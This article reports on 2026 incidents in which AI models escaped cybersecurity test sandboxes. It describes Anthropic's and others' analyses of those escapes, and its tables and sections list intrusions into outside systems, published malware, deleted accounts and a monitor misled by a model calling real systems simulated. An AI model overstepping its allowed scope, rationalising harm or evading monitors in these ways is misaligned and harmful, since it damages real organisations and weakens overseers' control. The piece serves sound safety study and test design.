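| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its own target unreachable, and the command for giving up did not work | Entered an outsider's machine, changed its settings and read one person's private information |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company had almost the same name as the fictional target | Downloaded the company's user data and deleted an account |
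| Claude Mythos 5 | It found credentials that led to the real internet | Published malicious software in a public library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model got into one company's database |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically partway through | Broke into an outside company's system, then stopped when it recognised the company as real |

Other developers have had similar incidents. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) covers further cases.

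### From an operational failure to a fault in the models

Prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and reported the first three incidents on 30 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called them "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. In their written reasoning, the models often described the internet as a simulation, which Anthropic thought was arguably reasonable given what it had told them. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself.

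By September, Anthropic had changed its view of the incidents. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it blamed two behaviours. The first was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The second was recklessness, in which a model keeps pursuing its task even when this could do harm. Anthropic also conceded that what the models had written did not justify its earlier strong claims about what they believed.

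The findings came largely from replaying the transcripts. To test for biased reasoning, the researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from its incident separately. The copies rated 79% of the pieces as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions.

To test for recklessness, the researchers replayed the incident from the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real. With these signs, the model wrote that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without them. It abandoned the original plan only when the researchers stated unambiguously that the system was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of replays.

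The research model's decision to stop was also less reassuring than it had seemed. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

One company built all four exercises, so The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the incidents as a problem with how tests are supplied. That explains how the models reached the internet, but not how Mythos 5 behaved in a separate test by the UK AISI, which gave it internet access on purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Some of AISI's prompts were faulty and left no permitted solution, but *Deviant Machines* (2026) notes that AISI does not think this fully explains the behaviour, because some agents acted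 the same way with correct instructions.

### Behaviour, severity or conditions

Anthropic already knew about both behaviours. Claude Fable 5 had rationalised price-fixing in a business test after calling the practice unethical, and Claude Mythos Preview had recklessly searched for users' credentials. But Anthropic had not been measuring biased reasoning closely, so although it had described the fault, it had no property to check from one model to the next.

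It had also underestimated how severe the consequences could be. Counting the mild cases more carefully would probably not have helped. Late in training, a classifier flagged mild biased reasoning in 2.0% of training episodes for Mythos 5 and 2.5% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 looked slightly better by that measure, but it did far worse when Anthropic later recreated the incidents.

The main failure was in the choice of test conditions. Anthropic writes that its testing "did not anticipate" the incidents, because it had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope. Most tests have a permitted solution, so a model can succeed without breaking any rules. Without one, a model that keeps trying has to look outside the exercise's scope, and mixed signs of realism make that easier to justify.

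Testers may not have needed the full combination of conditions to reveal the problem. After the incidents, Anthropic gave its models ordinary programming tasks that they could complete only by probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox. Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, all older than Mythos 5, tried to cross the boundary in 48–70% of runs. A task the models could not complete inside the sandbox was enough to elicit this behavior, without any hacking exercise. This condition is also easy to think of, because machines break down, as they did in two of the four incidents.

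A test with an impossible task might have revealed a difference between two versions of Mythos 5 in time to change which one Anthropic released. Only one version had trained on some early exercises that taught it to respect boundaries, for example by rewarding it for accepting that a task was impossible. Audits at the time found the version without these exercises slightly worse, but within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic chose that version, but now thinks removing the exercises was a mistake.

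Asking the model about its situation would have been a poor substitute for testing its behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed AISI's incident in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the model's target was a real person outside the exercise. The more they added, the more often Mythos 5 said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still continued the attack in every sample. With an added section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 samples. An auditor who had chosen to verify that the model *recognises* a harmful attack would often have found that it did, even though this recognition did not stop the model from attacking.

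### Recreating the incidents

Anthropic then used its internal version of Petri to build simulated exercises with the missing conditions. It counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The older models ranged from 21% to 39%, so Mythos 5 was unusual, and the newest models were not clearly better than the ones before Mythos 5.

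These figures do not predict how the models would behave in ordinary use, because the auditor actively tries to provoke bad behaviour and Anthropic does not know how often tasks like these occur outside tests. In every harmful run, the model also treated something in its surroundings as fake, which is correct in a simulation. This makes it hard to tell whether a model has reasoned badly or has correctly recognised an unconvincing test.

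The same difficulty affects apparent improvements. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than earlier models in AISI's replays, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it was more likely to suspect that someone was evaluating its alignment.

### Which monitors would have caught the originals

Anthropic also ran several safeguards on the transcripts of the first three incidents.

| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
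|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber filters for released models | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
| Filter on risky actions in the coding tool's automatic mode | Denied 66% of actions | Denied 7% | Denied 55% |
| Monitor that reads transcripts afterwards | Missed it | Caught it | Caught it |

The first two are not used in cybersecurity tests because they would flag so much of the work. The third monitor reads the model's reasoning as well as its actions, and it treated Mythos 5's explanation that the environment was simulated as true. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, but about 50% when the researchers removed the reasoning. The opposite happened with the research model, because the monitor detected the harm only when the model wrote about it. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would therefore have caught all three.

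Anthropic reports that a new live monitor, which blocks attempts to escape a test, reliably catches these behaviours. But Anthropic built the monitor after the incidents, so the incidents are not a held-out test of it.

### Looking for more cases

The first review had missed some transcripts of runs with internet access. Anthropic found them in August while collecting material for METR, and they included the Opus 4.6 incident from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious.

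That is better evidence than the first review provided, but finding four out of four known cases is consistent with a detection rate as low as 47%. The scan would also have missed reckless behaviour that never involved the internet. Its second stage relied on an AI model reading transcripts, the same method the monitor was using when it missed Mythos 5.

METR agreed to investigate all four incidents independently for an initial eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and staff. It does not appear to have published its findings yet. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is separate work, based only on the company's August risk report.

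### Always one step behind?

Anthropic's standard pre-release testing now includes capture-the-flag exercises with no permitted solution, tasks that tempt a model to leave its sandbox, and a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic is also adding tests that last thousands of steps and tests with several agents.

For real cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic wants to remove the conditions that caused trouble. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it asks outside testers to confirm that each task is solvable and to state the task's limits as instructions. If a model finds the internet open, "You should not access the internet" still makes sense, but "You do not have internet access" is false and may confuse the model.

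One objection is that a developer who adds a test after each incident will always be testing for past failures. The new scenarios cover what went wrong in the summer of 2026, but the next failure may arise under different conditions. Anthropic thinks its tests probably have further gaps.

Researchers can get more than one new test from an incident by varying its conditions and seeing which ones change the model's behavior. When Anthropic replayed the Opus 4.7 incident, adding evidence that the target was a real business made no difference, but adding a notice that access was not permitted cut how often the model acted against the target from about 69% to 23%. Tests of that model should therefore vary what it has permission to do.

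*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) applies the same idea to the Hugging Face incident, in which agents coordinated through a shared message board. Of 35 agents that lacked a key they needed, 11 posted requests for it on a board that their configuration listed. When the configuration did not list the board, none of 70 agents posted. In another version, 39 of 50 agents without a key posted despite a rule in the prompt against messaging other workers. A sandbox builder could learn from this to remove shared services instead of relying on a rule.

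Tests built this way can also find behaviour that did not occur in the original incident. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, had a model draft 100 simulated scenarios based on the summer's incidents. In each one, earlier attempts at a hard task had failed and internet access seemed to have been left open by accident. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside software project in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

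In the ten scenarios that most often led to trouble, GPT-6 Astra also tended to ask for permission first. It always received the same automatic reply, to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval. Adding one line, that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, reduced the attacks from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. AISI ran these tests before the model's public release, according to its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), so in this case lessons from incidents with older models informed pre-release testing of a new one.

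Testing combinations of conditions need not take many scenarios. Suppose a tester lists ten conditions that can each be present or absent, such as an impossible task, an unclear scope or a realistic target. They form 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, but 12 well-chosen scenarios are enough to include every present-or-absent combination of any three conditions. If a failure requires three of the listed conditions together, at least one of the 12 scenarios will contain them. The tester still has to run that scenario enough times to see the failure, and another condition in the scenario might suppress it.

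Other people's incidents can help identify which conditions belong on the list. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) catalogues 92 safety failures that involved no attacker and compares them with InjecAgent, an established set of 1,054 security tests for agents. Each test includes an attacker's instruction, so an agent's results would provide no information about failures like those of Mythos 5.

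Conditions that have never caused trouble cannot be in any catalogue. For these, Anthropic relies partly on live monitors, which halt a run when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet, whatever led it to do so.
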